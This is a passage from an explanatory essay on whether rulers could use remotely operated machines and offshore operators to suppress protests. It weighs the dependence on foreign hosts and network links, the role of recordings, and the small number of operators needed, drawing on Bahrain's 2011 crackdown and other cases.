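Offshore operators could give a ruler many of the same advantages at less cost. They would need no housing or citizenship, and no crowd could reach them. They would have no friends among the protesters and might know almost nothing about the country they were policing. No government is known to use operators in another country to police its own people or fire on them, but the technology exists. Companies already run store robots in Tokyo from Manila and watch American shops from India, and a soldier in a control room can fire a gun at the Gaza fence.

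A government that tried this would have less hold over its operators than Bahrain had over its recruits. Bahrain could imprison al-Ghanmi, but it could not easily have arrested someone in another country who refused to fire or gave the recordings to a journalist. The host government could also close the control centre, or demand favours for leaving it open. A ruler would depend less on his own people but more on another state, much as Myanmar's rebels depended on China for parts.

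A government that relied on operators abroad would also depend on its network connection to them. Governments often shut down the internet during protests, as Egypt did in 2011, so such a government would need a separate link that stayed open. Its opponents would have good reason to attack that link and the machines. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters cut down lamp posts that they suspected of holding surveillance equipment.

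Remote operation can also record what each operator saw and did, which might restrain both operators and their commanders. EFF notes that many American cities publish the path and purpose of every police drone flight, often in real time. But records help the public only if courts, journalists or legislators can obtain them. Israel's army could keep secret how many people it had killed with its remote-controlled guns. A commander could also use the recordings to identify and remove operators who hesitate.

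The greatest danger is how few operators a ruler would need. Bahrain's 2,500 Pakistani recruits could fill about 600 posts around the clock. If machines could do the same work and each operator ran four of them, about 625 operators would be enough. A ruler could vet 625 people individually and replace any who objected, and most citizens would never meet an operator.

Machines cannot yet do the same work, because most repression is manual labour. Bahrain detained nearly 3,000 people during its state of emergency in 2011. Police had to find them, enter their homes, handcuff them and guard them in cells. Remote operators with cameras and guns could have followed a crowd or fired into it, but they could not have arrested anybody. Firing on protesters can also make a ruler's problem worse. The crowds in Bahrain grew after police killed the first protesters. A ruler with too few officers to make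 arrests would have to choose between watching such crowds and killing more people.
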